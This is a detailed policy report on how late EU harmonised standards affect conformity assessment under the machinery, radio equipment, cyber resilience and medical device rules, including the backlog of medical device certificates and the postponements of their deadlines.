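The infusion pump needed a notified body whether or not a standard had been cited, so late citation made its file longer but did not change who assessed it. But for a list of dangerous machines, as with toys, the manufacturer must use a notified body if the standard is late or incomplete. EU rules for connected devices, such as internet-linked cameras and toys, contain much the same condition.

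### The condition in the Machinery Directive

The current law is *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), usually called the Machinery Directive. Its Annex IV lists 23 categories of machines and safety components. The machines include circular saws, chainsaws, metal presses, plastics-moulding machines, refuse trucks that compress their load, and devices that lift people more than three metres. The safety components include sensors that detect a person near a blade.

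Under Article 12, *Procedures for assessing the conformity of machinery*, the manufacturer of a machine not listed in Annex IV always assesses it alone, regardless of standards. The manufacturer of an Annex IV machine may do so only if it built the machine to cited harmonised standards that cover "all of the relevant essential health and safety requirements". Otherwise it must choose between type-examination, in which a notified body examines the design and a specimen of the machine, and full quality assurance, in which the body approves and audits the manufacturer's quality system.

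The Directive treats a manufacturer that had no standard to follow like one that ignored the standards, as the rules for toys do. It also treats a firm whose standard covers nineteen of the twenty requirements relevant to its press like a firm that used no standard.

Most kinds of machine are not listed in Annex IV, though. If the standard for a packaging machine or a conveyor is late, the manufacturer cannot rely on the presumption of conformity but still does not need a notified body. The extra work for notified bodies therefore depends on how many late standards cover listed machines, rather than on the total number of late standards.

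### What the Machinery Regulation changes

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) replaces the Directive from 20 January 2027. Its Annex I divides the listed products into six categories that always need a notified body (Part A) and nineteen that keep the old condition (Part B).

| Product | Under the Directive | Under the Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted machines | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
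| Saws, presses, moulding machines, devices for lifting people | Self-assessment if cited standards cover everything relevant | The same condition |
| Vehicle servicing lifts, cartridge-operated tools, removable drive shafts and their guards | Self-assessment if cited standards cover everything relevant | Always a notified body |
| Safety components and systems that use machine learning and can evolve | No category of their own | Always a notified body |

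The Regulation also words the condition for Part B more narrowly, requiring standards "specific to that category" of machine. Some standards are general, covering matters such as guards or control systems, while others cover one type of machine. On a strict reading, a firm with a new kind of saw could apply every general standard and still need a certifier because no committee had written a standard for that saw. The Regulation widens the condition in one respect by accepting common specifications as well as harmonised standards, but the Commission may adopt these specifications only in limited circumstances.

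The cost of a missing standard falls mainly on small firms, since they make up about 98 percent of machinery companies, according to the legislators. The Regulation requires notified bodies to consider small firms' needs when setting fees, but it does not specify the size of any reduction.

The main additions to Part A are safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. The legislators said these systems always need an outside assessment because they depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and are connected to other systems, all of which could make harm more likely or more severe.

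A camera can be used to stop a bandsaw when a hand comes near the blade. If the camera follows fixed rules written by engineers, it is a device for detecting people, which is in Part B, and its maker can assess it without a notified body once suitable standards are cited. If it uses machine learning and can change its own behaviour, it is in Part A, and a notified body must assess it whatever standards exist. That assessment covers only the learning system, not the whole saw, and the saw's manufacturer need not repeat it if the camera's supplier has already had the system certified.

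The boundary is less clear for a camera whose neural network learned from thousands of images in the factory but does not change after sale. The Regulation's preamble excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and that only carries out programmed functions. The camera's network no longer evolves, but its behaviour was learned rather than programmed in the ordinary sense. In 2025 manufacturers were still complaining that it was unsettled whether the exclusion covers such networks, which determines if a large class of vision systems needs a certifier.

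Products in Part A follow the same conformity assessment route whether or not a standard exists. Without a standard, the notified body has to judge the product against the text of the law. The law requires, for example, that a self-evolving machine stay within its "defined task and movement space" and keep records of its safety-related decisions for a year. The AI Act also links standards to self-assessment for some high-risk systems, and a 2026 amendment changed how the Act treats machinery.

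### Keeping an old standard alive: EN 954-1

The Machinery Directive began to apply on 29 December 2009, one day after EN 954-1 was due to stop giving a presumption of conformity. Designers had long used this 1996 European standard for the safety functions of control systems, such as cutting the power when someone opens a guard. Nearly every powered machine has at least one such function.

The replacement, EN ISO 13849-1, was available on time but difficult to use. Automation World's *Europe Extends the Transition to EN ISO 13849-1* reports that it had been a harmonised standard since May 2007, more than two and a half years earlier.

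EN 954-1 classed a safety circuit mainly by its structure. A designer might show that if one of a saw's two power switches stuck, the other would still stop the saw. EN ISO 13849-1 also requires the designer to estimate how likely the circuit is to fail dangerously per hour. This requires knowing how long each component lasts before a dangerous failure, how many faults the system detects by itself, and whether a single cause, such as overheating, could disable both switches at once.

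Component makers had often not published the lifetimes of their parts. Drives & Controls' *EC delays Machinery Directive changes by at least three years* reports that machine builders complained to the Commission about the missing data. Without the data, the maker of a listed machine could not show that it had applied the new standard properly, and would have needed a notified body once the old standard lapsed.

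The decision to extend EN 954-1 came three weeks before the Machinery Directive applied. *EN 954-1 extension confirmed as two years* (2009) describes rumours of an extension, official confirmation that it would run to the end of 2012, and then a reversal. On 8 December 2009, the Commission's machinery working group decided by majority to keep the old standard's presumption of conformity until 31 December 2011. The Official Journal published the extension on 29 December, the day the Directive began to apply.

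The extension let firms keep assessing their own machines while component makers produced the data, but it also kept a weaker standard in use. Paul Laidler, a safety consultant who welcomed the delay, told Drives & Controls that EN 954-1 left out whole areas, including programmable safety equipment, which did not exist when the standard was written. Peter Still of Schneider Electric, a supplier of control equipment, said the standard was "not really rigorous enough" for many complex machines. Schneider had a commercial reason to say this because it had already invested in products for the new standard. Laidler had no such reason and raised a similar concern.

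Extending the old standard, EN 954-1, did not help every manufacturer. Control Global quotes the safety equipment maker Pilz, which pointed out that committees had since written or revised several machine standards without including EN 954-1 as a basis for the presumption of conformity. Makers of those machines could not simply keep relying on EN 954-1, even though the general extension seemed to allow it. Firms that had paid to switch by the original deadline gained nothing from the extension.

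This fix was easier than the one in the medical device sector because an older standard existed and the Commission was willing to accept it under the new law. The same approach would be harder for machine learning or cybersecurity requirements, which often have no earlier standard to extend.

### The machinery standards before January 2027

The gap is much wider under the new Regulation. More than 800 standards are cited under the Directive, over 700 of them for particular types of machine, according to KAN's *The new Machinery Regulation and what it means for harmonized standards*. KAN also points out that the Regulation replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027 with no transition period. Machines already on the market can still be sold, and certificates issued under the Directive stay valid until they expire. But an identical machine that its maker first sells on or after that date must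 meet the Regulation.

*New Machinery Regulation*, published by IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports that CEN and CENELEC thought the 30-month transition period in the Commission's draft law was too short and asked for 36 months. The final law allowed 42, but the Commission took 18 of those months to adopt its standardisation request, M/605, which left the committees 24 months to write the standards.

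The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 20.1.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists thirteen new health and safety requirements, including the safety of self-evolving systems and autonomous mobile machines, and the protection of safety functions against tampering. Because so many standards were involved, the Commission requested work by subject area instead of naming each document, as it had done for medical devices.

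The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) set two deadlines for most subjects. Standards bodies had to address the new requirements by 20 January 2026 and complete less urgent updates by 20 January 2034, seven years after the Regulation applies. They had one year to meet the first deadline, though such work takes about three years on average. Their draft work programme was not due until July 2025, halfway through that year.

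Some of the priority standards missed the January 2026 deadline, according to IBF Solutions. In spring 2026, *M/605*, a catalogue by the standards retailer iTeh Standards, showed 32 standards under the request, many of them still drafts.

On 21 October 2026, three months before the Regulation was due to apply, the Commission had not cited any standards under it. It was preparing a first list and expected to publish it before the end of the year. The list would carry over the "vast majority" of the old standards, with restrictions where they do not cover a new requirement.

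To decide which standards need a restriction, the technical committees checked each one for gaps against only the new or heavily amended requirements relevant to the machine. CEN and CENELEC did not present a new template for the annex that links a standard to the Regulation until September 2026, so many revised standards will probably reach the Commission after the application date.

The European Commission was still updating the old list in September 2026, when its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) cited more than 60 new or revised standards under the Directive, including new editions for industrial robots. It based these citations on requests from 2006 and 2010. The same decision repeals the whole list from 20 January 2027, so these citations will last about four and a half months unless the Commission carries them over.

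#### What a restriction does to a press brake

One standard cited in that update was EN ISO 6909:2026, for press brakes, which bend sheet metal between a moving tool and a fixed one. Most hand-loaded press brakes are listed in Annex IV of the Directive and in Part B of the Regulation. Suppose a firm makes one with a networked controller so that its technicians can diagnose faults remotely.

Until 19 January 2027, a press-brake manufacturer can assess its own machine if the cited standards cover all the relevant requirements of the Machinery Directive. From 20 January, a new requirement called "protection against corruption" also applies. Connecting another device must not make the press dangerous, and the manufacturer must protect safety software against accidental or deliberate changes. If the Commission carries over the press-brake standard but excludes this requirement, the standard will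 no longer cover all the relevant requirements and the manufacturer will need a notified body. This is so even though the press may be as well protected as one built to a complete standard.

In October 2026 Commission officials showed the expert group on machinery what such restrictions might look like. They used the example of EN 1417:2023, the standard for roller mills that process rubber and plastics. Following it would give no presumption of conformity with the rules on protection against corruption, or with parts of the rules on control systems and moving parts. Roller mills are not listed in Annex I, so their makers would still assess the mills themselves. If the standard for a press or an injection-moulding machine were restricted in the same way, many of those machines would have to be assessed by a certifier.

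The missing standard should not affect a simple saw with no software or outside connection, because a requirement applies only if the machine presents the hazard it addresses. A cybersecurity certificate under an EU scheme can give a presumption of conformity with the requirement on protection against corruption, even without a standard. But the Machinery Regulation does not list such certificates among the conditions for self-assessment, so as worded, a press-brake maker with a certificate would probably still need a notified body.

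#### The missing cybersecurity standard

CENELEC is writing prEN 50742, a standard for this requirement. It started in summer 2024, before the Commission had made its request. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* describes the draft's method. The manufacturer first identifies the software, data and connections on which safety depends. It then estimates how easily someone could tamper with them by comparing an attacker's likely skill with the effort an attack would take. Finally, it assigns each safety function one of four security levels, from SRSL0 for completely isolated networks to SRSL3 where an attack is highly likely, and chooses protections to match.

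A firm that already follows IEC 62443, an established series of industrial cybersecurity standards, may use that series instead. The draft also requires readable records of software changes and includes two worked examples, a packaging machine and a radio-controlled crane. Other standards cover the general safety of control systems.

iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) records that public comment on prEN 50742 ended in February 2026. By October, national bodies were voting on the final draft. If they approve it, the Commission must still check and cite it. At the average speed of 2026, that would happen around late summer 2027, more than half a year after the requirement begins to apply. A strict reading of "specific to that category" could prolong the problem, because prEN 50742 is a general standard. Committees may have to bring it into their standards for individual machines before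 makers of listed machines can self-assess again.

#### The request for more time

IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four European industry associations asked the Commission in 2025 to postpone the hardest parts of the Machinery Regulation. The associations represent makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials-handling equipment. They wanted the cybersecurity requirements to apply from 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's wider law on digital products, takes full effect. They wanted the requirements for machine-learning safety systems to apply at least two years after the Commission had finished explaining the rules.

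The European Trade Union Confederation opposed both requests in November 2025. It argued that AI-based safety systems were high-risk for good reason, and that firms had known for years about the dangers of remote access. It said that a firm that had not prepared by then would not do so with more time.

That is a fair reply to firms that say they cannot design the protection in time, but it does not help a firm that has designed it well and still needs a certifier because the standard is late. The industry's remedy, however, went further than this problem required. It would have suspended the safety requirement itself for almost eleven months, for both listed and unlisted machines.

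In an updated paper from March 2026, the associations dropped the machine learning request without giving a reason. They kept the cybersecurity request and put compliance costs at more than €1 million for each platform architecture, with some manufacturers facing €5 million. These estimates come from firms asking for relief and do not separate the cost of the missing standard from the cost of making machines secure.

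The associations do not seem to have got the postponement. The Commission can amend the list of machines in Annex I, but changing the date of the essential requirements would have required Parliament and the Council to act. In September 2026 the Commission still gave 20 January 2027 as the changeover date. Its October examples of restrictions dealt with the cybersecurity requirements, and including those would have made little sense if it expected a postponement.

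### Connected devices and EN 18031

The EU had already followed a similar sequence with wireless products. The 2014 Radio Equipment Directive contained three requirements, on harm to networks, protection of personal data and fraud, that had no effect until the Commission activated them. In October 2021 the Commission adopted Regulation 2022/30, which applied them to many internet-connected devices from 1 August 2024. The privacy requirement also covered toys, childcare products and wearables that handle personal data, such as baby monitors and fitness trackers.

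Article 17 of the Radio Equipment Directive allows a manufacturer to self-assess against these requirements only if it has fully applied cited standards. If it has not, or if no cited standards exist, it needs a notified body's type-examination or an approved quality system. This condition resembles the one for listed machines but covers far more products. It is less severe in one way, because the notified body assesses only the requirements for which cited standards are missing or not fully applied.

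The Commission sent its standardisation request only in August 2022, seven months after publishing the rules, and gave the standards bodies until September 2023. They needed longer, so in July 2023 the Commission postponed the rules by a year, to 1 August 2025. Had it kept the original date, every manufacturer of the devices covered would have needed a notified body to assess cybersecurity, even if its products were secure.

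CEN and CENELEC published the standards, the three parts of EN 18031, in August 2024, the month the rules were originally due to apply. The Commission cited them on 30 January 2025, six months after the original date and six months before the postponed one.

The Commission also attached restrictions. EN 18031 allowed for devices whose users could choose not to set a password, but the Commission refused those devices the presumption of conformity. A company selling a home security camera that can be used without a password, for example, can either remove that option and assess the camera itself, or keep the option and pay a notified body to assess it. Many firms could therefore avoid the cost of a notified body by removing the insecure feature.

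Another restriction covered toys and childcare products, because the standard did not ensure that a parent or guardian could control access. A further restriction covered devices that handle money, because the Commission found that none of the standard's methods for checking secure updates was sufficient by itself. This restriction was harder to avoid through design because the weakness lay in the standard's test criteria, so makers of payment devices were more likely than camera makers to need a certifier.

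EN 18031 is useful evidence in the dispute over whether the Commission's checks protect the public or mostly waste time. The Commission restricted the standard because of substantive problems, including a security risk as obvious as a camera without a password, rather than missing edition numbers or badly drafted annexes. Because it still cited the rest of the standard, manufacturers whose products didn't have these problems could keep using self-assessment. An outright refusal would have taken that option away from all manufacturers.

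Manufacturers had only six months to plan between learning of the restrictions and the day the rules applied. In that time, a firm that needed a notified body had to find one, supply the evidence and make any changes. There seems to be no public count of how many products took this route, so the effect on certifiers is hard to judge.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies a similar condition to software and to almost all products with a digital connection. Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers of ordinary products may self-assess with or without standards. Makers of "important" products in class I, which include password managers, browsers, routers and smart-home security cameras, may self-assess only if they have fully applied cited standards, common specifications or a suitable cybersecurity certification scheme. Makers of class II products, which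 include firewalls, need an outside assessment even if they have applied standards. Makers of free and open-source products in either class may still self-assess if they publish the technical documentation.

The Commission requested 41 standards in February 2025, two months after the Act entered into force and almost three years before its main duties apply. This was much quicker than for machinery or radio equipment. The Commission set deadlines of August 2026 for the general standards on security by design and vulnerability handling, October 2026 for standards on particular important and critical products, and October 2027 for general technical security measures.

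The October 2026 group matters most for self-assessment because it contains the standards for class I products. Even if a standard meets that deadline, the Commission, at its average speed, would not cite it until around July 2027, about five months before the Act applies. A six-month delay in drafting or checking would therefore force makers of the affected products to find a notified body or another accepted scheme. The general technical standards are due only six weeks before the Act applies, and at the same speed the Commission would not cite them until mid-2028.

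A press brake with a networked controller may fall under both this Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Commission therefore asked CEN and CENELEC to coordinate the two sets of cybersecurity standards and suggested developing some of the standards jointly. This could save manufacturers from duplicate tests, but a delay in one set could also hold up the other.

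## The queue for medical device certificates and the repeated postponements

When a late standard sends makers of machinery or connected devices to notified bodies, the effect on them depends on whether those bodies have enough capacity. Medical devices are the best test, because every device above the lowest risk class needs a notified body whatever standards exist. By October 2022, nineteen months before the last certificates under the old directives were due to expire, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new regulation and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The EU then moved the deadline to 2027 and 2028. By 2025, notified bodies were laying off staff because too little work was coming in.

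### Why every notified body had to apply again

Under the old directives, each member state designated notified bodies mostly on its own judgement, and some states were stricter than others. In 2010 French authorities found that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone while a German notified body audited its quality system. The 2017 regulation set tougher rules for notified bodies' staff, independence and procedures. It also cancelled every existing designation on the day it began to apply, so even a body that had certified pacemakers for twenty years had to seek designation through the same process as a new one.

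The applicant tells its national authority which kinds of device it wants to assess. The authority checks the documents. A joint team of experts from the Commission and other member states then reviews them and visits the applicant with the authority. The applicant has to correct the faults they find. The Medical Device Coordination Group makes a recommendation, and the member state notifies the Commission and the other member states of the designation, and they can object. The designation takes effect the day after the Commission publishes it.

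Bodies could seek designation under the medical device regulation from November 2017, three and a half years before it began to apply in May 2021. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* counts 18 designated bodies at the end of 2020, 25 at the end of 2021, 36 in 2022, 42 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. Fewer than half of today's notified bodies were therefore available when the regulation began to apply. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise the device rules, concedes that the number was "very low" and that this created bottlenecks.

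The number of notified bodies is a poor guide to how much work they can do. Two of Team-NB's 41 members had each issued more than 1,000 certificates under the device and diagnostics regulations by the end of 2025, while the median member had issued 68. Each body is also designated only for certain kinds of device, so a heart valve maker cannot use one designated only for hearing aids and similar products.

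### Working out the queue

The Commission began collecting figures from notified bodies in February 2021. A Commission-funded research team has continued the work since 2023, and its results appear in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). The figures are running totals, so subtracting certificates from applications gives the approximate size of the queue.

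| | October 2022 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications filed | 8,120 | 32,898 |
| Certificates issued | 1,990 | 18,010 |
| Gap | 6,130 | 14,888 |
| Recent certificates per month | about 150 | about 490 |
| Months needed to close the gap | 40 | 31 |
| Months left before the deadline | 19 | 22 or 34, depending on risk |

In the six months to October 2022, notified bodies issued 921 certificates, or about 150 a month. At that pace they would have needed 40 months to close the gap, but the deadline was 19 months away. Manufacturers filed 1,932 applications in those six months, about twice the number of certificates issued, so the queue was still growing.

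The 40-month estimate was too pessimistic about how fast notified bodies would issue certificates. They issued another 6,910 by June 2024, more than the entire gap of October 2022. But manufacturers filed almost 18,000 further applications in the same period. Most of the eventual demand had not yet joined the queue in 2022, so a calculation based only on the applications already filed left most of it out.

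The pace is harder to measure for February 2026. Notified bodies issued 5,833 certificates in the previous twelve months. At that rate, the gap would close in 31 months, as shown in the table, or around September 2028. That is after the end-2027 deadline for the riskiest devices but before the end-2028 deadline for the rest. The latest four months alone are misleading, because a few notified bodies changed how they count and the running total barely rose. At the pace of those months, closing the gap would take almost ten years. At the pace before the change, about 670 certificates a month, it would take 22 months.

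#### What the gap leaves out

The gap does not equal the number of devices waiting for a certificate. The applications include 989 that notified bodies refused, others that manufacturers withdrew or moved to a different body, and 9,724 requests to change something already certified, all of which make the queue look longer than it is. But one application can lead to several certificates, so the totals can also hide some applicants who are still waiting.

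Only about 9,700 of the certificates, slightly more than half, were the first of their kind for the manufacturer or product. The others were reissued versions.

Leaving out the changes, the refusals and the reissued certificates gives a queue of roughly 12,500 applications. Notified bodies issued about 200 first-time certificates a month in January and February 2026, and about 400 a month during most of 2025, before the change in counting. At these rates, the queue would take between two and a half and five years to clear. This estimate is rough because two months is a short period and the count still includes withdrawn applications, but it suggests that the simpler calculation may be too optimistic for 2026.

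### How long a certificate takes

A manufacturer may need two kinds of certificate. One covers its quality system. The other, for the riskiest devices, covers the notified body's examination of the product's technical file.

Signing an agreement with a notified body is fairly quick. In 65 percent of cases it happens within two months of the manufacturer's application, and in about 6 percent it takes longer than six months. The assessment takes much longer. Of the notified bodies that had issued a quality system certificate, 62 percent said it usually took 13 to 18 months from agreement to certificate, and 30 percent said 6 to 12 months. When they also had to certify the product, 51 percent said 13 to 18 months and 41 percent said longer.

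Notified bodies say that many files arrive incomplete. In February 2026, only 14 of 52 said that more than half of their submissions were complete on arrival. The proportion has hardly changed since October 2022, when it was 10 of 32.

Team-NB has made a stronger claim, that 65 percent of files lack at least half of the required information. The statement is reported in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026). The survey itself seems to show that 65 percent of Team-NB's members find no more than half of their files complete. One sign of this is that the percentages for 2022 are exact fractions of the 25 members Team-NB had that year. A file missing one test report would count as incomplete, so the figure doesn't measure how much information is missing. Notified bodies also have an interest in blaming their customers for delays.

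These durations include both the months a notified body spends reviewing a file and the months it spends waiting for the manufacturer. Separating the two reliably would be difficult, because only 17 of 53 notified bodies had a system that could supply data on certification timelines at the end of 2025, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute.

The same survey round has indirect evidence that manufacturers account for a good part of the time. Of the 52 notified bodies for medical devices, 48 said manufacturers were asking to send their technical files later. Twenty said this affected more than half of their files, and nearly all said it disrupted their schedules. Fewer bodies, 31, reported requests to delay audits of quality systems.

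### Four postponements

Under the original plan, the regulation would apply from 26 May 2020, and certificates issued under the directives could remain valid until May 2024 at the latest. Between those dates, a manufacturer could keep selling a legacy device if it did not significantly change the design or intended purpose. A new device needed a certificate under the regulation from the start.

| Regulation | Adopted | What it changed |
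|---|---|---|
| 2020/561 | April 2020 | Moved the application date from May 2020 to May 2021 |
| 2022/112 | January 2022 | Extended the transition for older diagnostic tests for the first time |
| 2023/607 | March 2023 | Let legacy devices stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028 instead of May 2024 |
| 2024/1860 | June 2024 | Let older diagnostic tests stay on sale until the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029 |

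The first postponement was a response to Covid-19. Manufacturers, hospitals and authorities were struggling to supply masks and ventilators, and the legislators did not want them to change regulatory systems at the same time. They kept the May 2024 deadline for legacy devices, which shortened the transition from four years to three. The first cited standards were seven weeks late, and would have been almost fourteen months late without the postponement.

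By late 2022 few people in Brussels expected the May 2024 deadline to hold. Citeline's *European Parliament Calls For Risk-Related Extensions Under MDR And IVDR* reports that Parliament's health committee urged the Commission to act quickly "given that a deferral is inevitable". The committee wanted the length of any delay to depend on a device's risk. The Commission proposed an extension in January 2023, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in March.

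Regulation 2023/607 gave the riskiest devices, including most implants, until 31 December 2027. The others, from infusion pumps to contact lenses, have until 31 December 2028. The extension applies only if:

- the device still complies with the old directive and poses no unacceptable risk to health or safety
- the manufacturer has made no significant change to its design or intended purpose
- the manufacturer had a quality system that met the new regulation, and had applied to a notified body, by 26 May 2024
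- the manufacturer and the notified body had signed an agreement by 26 September 2024.

The regulation also revived some expired certificates, for example where the manufacturer had signed an agreement with a notified body before the expiry date. It abolished a separate deadline for selling off stock so that distributors would not have to throw away safe devices.

Diagnostic tests, such as those for HIV or blood groups, have their own regulation, which applied from May 2022. The shortage of notified bodies was worse for these tests. Most makers had been able to assess their own tests under the old directive but needed a notified body under the new rules, and Team-NB counts only 7 bodies designated for diagnostics at the end of 2022. Legislators first extended the transition through Regulation 2022/112. Regulation 2024/1860 extended it again, with the earliest deadlines for the riskiest tests,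 and set deadlines from May 2025 to May 2027 for applying to a notified body. It also required makers of devices and diagnostics to give warning before they stop supplying a product if the interruption could seriously harm patients.

#### What the extensions rewarded

Suppose the infusion pump company from earlier also sells an older pump that it certified under the directives in 2019. It applied to a notified body in May 2024 and signed an agreement that September. It can sell the old pump until the end of 2028, and Regulation 2023/607 sets no earlier deadline for handing over the complete technical file. The company only has to follow the timetable it agrees with the notified body.

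If the company adds an automatic clamp to the old pump to prevent free flow, the clamp might count as a significant design change, unless it corrects a safety fault that the authorities already know about. If it counts as one, the improved pump would lose its legacy status and need a new certificate before the company could sell it. The condition makes sense, because otherwise manufacturers could use old certificates to sell what are really new devices. But it also gives the company a reason to leave the old design alone.

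A manufacturer that had its pump certified in 2022 gained little from being early. It paid for the assessment, and perhaps for new clinical data, years before its rivals had to. After two postponements for devices and two for diagnostics, manufacturers could reasonably expect another delay.

The application deadline did prompt manufacturers to apply. They filed 5,563 applications between February and June 2024, the largest four-month increase in the survey, and only about 2,500 in the next eight months. A manufacturer that missed the May 2024 deadline would have lost the right to sell its legacy device, and nobody seems to have doubted that the deadline would hold. But applying takes much less work than finishing a technical file, and the legislators had given manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028 to do that.

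### From shortage to layoffs

In 2025 the shortage turned into a lack of work. Team-NB's members had 8 percent fewer in-house staff working on conformity assessment than a year earlier, and 21 percent fewer subcontractors. Team-NB says this was the first drop in its members' staff in more than ten years. According to Eglovitch, the number of certificates under the two regulations doubled in each of 2023 and 2024 but grew by only 45 percent in 2025.

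Team-NB told Eglovitch that its members had been "forced to lay off staff" to keep operating. It said submissions were still falling, that it expected the decline to continue until the vote on revising the regulations, and that some notified bodies might close.

In the Austrian survey, all 53 notified bodies together had the equivalent of 4,897 full-time people working on conformity assessment at the end of 2025, 0.2 percent more than in June. Their own staff had grown by 4 percent, while contractor staffing had fallen by 11 percent. Both surveys could be right, since Team-NB compares the end of 2025 with a year earlier and leaves out non-members, which may have been hiring. Both show that notified bodies cut contractors, who are the easiest to let go. The fall in permanent staff is less certain, and Team-NB had a reason to emphasise it while Parliament was considering a reform that would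 reduce its members' work.

Many legacy devices still need certificates, though. At the end of 2025, 22 of 52 notified bodies said less than a quarter of their clients with old certificates had moved all the devices they intended to keep. None said all their clients had finished. Yet 48 of the 52 were accepting new clients.

The work may therefore arrive late and all at once. Training an assessor takes 12 to 18 months, according to Team-NB, so someone hired in December 2026 would be ready between December 2027 and June 2028, and the first deadline is the end of 2027. Makers of the riskiest devices have even less time, because they usually need both kinds of certificate and few notified bodies issue both in under 13 months. Those that have not yet sent their files will probably miss the deadline.

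### Too few notified bodies, poor files or deadlines that nobody believed

The Commission's proposal gives three reasons for the extensions: the requirements were much stricter and also applied to existing devices, notified bodies had limited capacity, and manufacturers were not prepared. Manufacturers usually emphasise the limited capacity, while notified bodies usually emphasise the lack of preparation. The figures support each side at different times.

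Limited capacity at notified bodies best explains the delays of the early years. Only 18 bodies had been designated five months before the regulation applied. In 2022 manufacturers were submitting applications twice as fast as notified bodies were issuing certificates, so even a perfect application would have had to wait. A queue was close to certain because the EU had cancelled every designation and required new certificates for almost every device above the lowest risk class within the same few years.

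By 2026 a lack of capacity was a much weaker explanation. Notified bodies have recorded 524 reasons for refusing applications since their designation. Of these, 30 were a lack of resources, 131 were incomplete applications, and 156 were devices outside the body's designation. These figures probably understate the shortage in the early years, because they leave out manufacturers that busy notified bodies turned away before they formally applied. But they are consistent with nearly all notified bodies now accepting new clients.

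Incomplete files lengthen each assessment, but they can't explain why the queue was a crisis in 2022 and notified bodies were short of work in 2025, because about the same share of notified bodies complained about them in both years. The system may also cause some of the incompleteness, since a manufacturer without a cited standard has less idea of what a complete file should contain. Nobody seems to have measured how much time this added.

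The most convincing explanation for the delays in 2025 is that manufacturers didn't expect the deadlines to hold. There were more notified bodies than in 2022 and much of the legacy work was unfinished, yet manufacturers were asking to send their files later. It is harder to tell how much this doubt mattered before the 2023 extension, because the figures show a missing application whether a firm couldn't find a notified body or was waiting for a postponement. The shortage of notified bodies also gave firms more reason to wait, since politicians were unlikely to let hospitals run out of devices.

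The shortage of notified bodies probably made the 2023 extension necessary, but the extension then removed much of the pressure that would have kept those bodies busy. Legislators could have kept more of that pressure by requiring complete technical files in stages, for example for a third of a manufacturer's devices each year. That would have spread out the work and shown much earlier which manufacturers were falling behind.

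### The December 2025 proposal

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to revise both regulations. Its evaluation had found that they caused unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks, uncertainty for companies and delays for patients, according to *Medical devices*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). The Commission now describes the repeated extensions as a "short-term solution" that left the underlying problems in place.

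Several of the changes would reduce the amount of work that needs a notified body:

- Certificates would no longer expire after five years. Notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews instead, in proportion to the device's risk.
- For medium-risk devices, a notified body would examine the technical file of one representative device for a whole group, or even for the manufacturer's entire range.
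- Some products would move to a lower risk class, including some software and reusable surgical instruments.
- Notified bodies could replace site visits with remote audits. Where there were no safety concerns they would audit every two years, and they would make unannounced visits only if they had a specific reason.

The Commission also wants to simplify the designation of notified bodies and end the full reassessments they undergo every five years, but joint teams would check on them at least every two years. Small manufacturers would pay lower fees, and national authorities would help settle disputes between manufacturers and notified bodies. A separate Commission draft, the *Commission Implementing Regulation laying down certain uniform quality management and procedural requirements* (2025), would make notified bodies follow more uniform procedures. The EESC, the EU's advisory committee,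 calls for predictable certification outcomes in its *Proposal for a Regulation* and warns against differences between notified bodies.

The Commission did not propose another general extension for legacy devices, but it made an exception for "orphan" devices, which serve small groups of patients. These could stay on sale after the deadlines, under certain conditions, if an expert panel confirmed that they qualified.

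If Parliament and the Council adopt them in time, these changes could shorten the queue by removing work from it, which no earlier postponement did. Until then, the proposal gives manufacturers another reason to wait. A software company whose product might move to a lower risk class next year would be unwise to pay for the stricter assessment now unless its deadline is very close. This probably explains why Team-NB expects submissions to keep falling until the vote.

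Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. *MDR-Reform*, a statement by the German pharmaceutical trade association Pharma Deutschland, welcomed the changes to risk classes and fees and put the possible savings at €3.3 billion a year. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection and certification companies, said that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Both associations' members have money at stake, because certification companies sell the checks that manufacturers would save on.

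The full Parliament is due to vote later in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Member states were already examining the proposal in July, according to IDF's *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a single text before it becomes law, and by then the makers of the riskiest legacy devices will have less than a year left.

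## Common specifications and other substitutes for missing standards

The Commission can write the missing technical detail itself, in common specifications, instead of postponing a law until its standards are ready. In 2025 Kommerskollegium counted ten product laws that allow this, and the EU is close to adding sixteen more. But the Commission seems to have adopted only three sets of common specifications so far, all under the medical device and diagnostics regulations, and none of them because a standard was late.

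### Who writes them and how binding they are

Commission officials draft common specifications, often with help from groups of national regulators such as the Medical Device Coordination Group. A committee of member state representatives then votes on the draft, and the Commission cannot adopt it if a qualified majority (at least 55 percent of member states with 65 percent of the EU's population) votes against. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI have no vote. Because the finished specifications are a legal act, the Commission publishes them in full in the Official Journal, where anyone can read them for free.

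The legal force of common specifications differs from law to law. Under the Machinery Regulation, they work much like harmonised standards. A press-brake manufacturer can either follow them and assess its own machine, or use its own method and go to a notified body.

The Medical Devices Regulation is stricter. It also gives a presumption of conformity, but its Article 9 requires manufacturers to follow common specifications unless they can "duly justify" a solution that is at least as safe and performs at least as well. Suppose the Commission adopted common specifications that limited how much of a drug an infusion pump may release when a nurse removes the tubing. A company that didn't follow them would have to show that its pump protects patients at least as well as one that stays within the limit. If the limit were in a harmonised standard instead, the company would only have to convince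 its notified body that the pump meets the regulation's general requirement to reduce risk.

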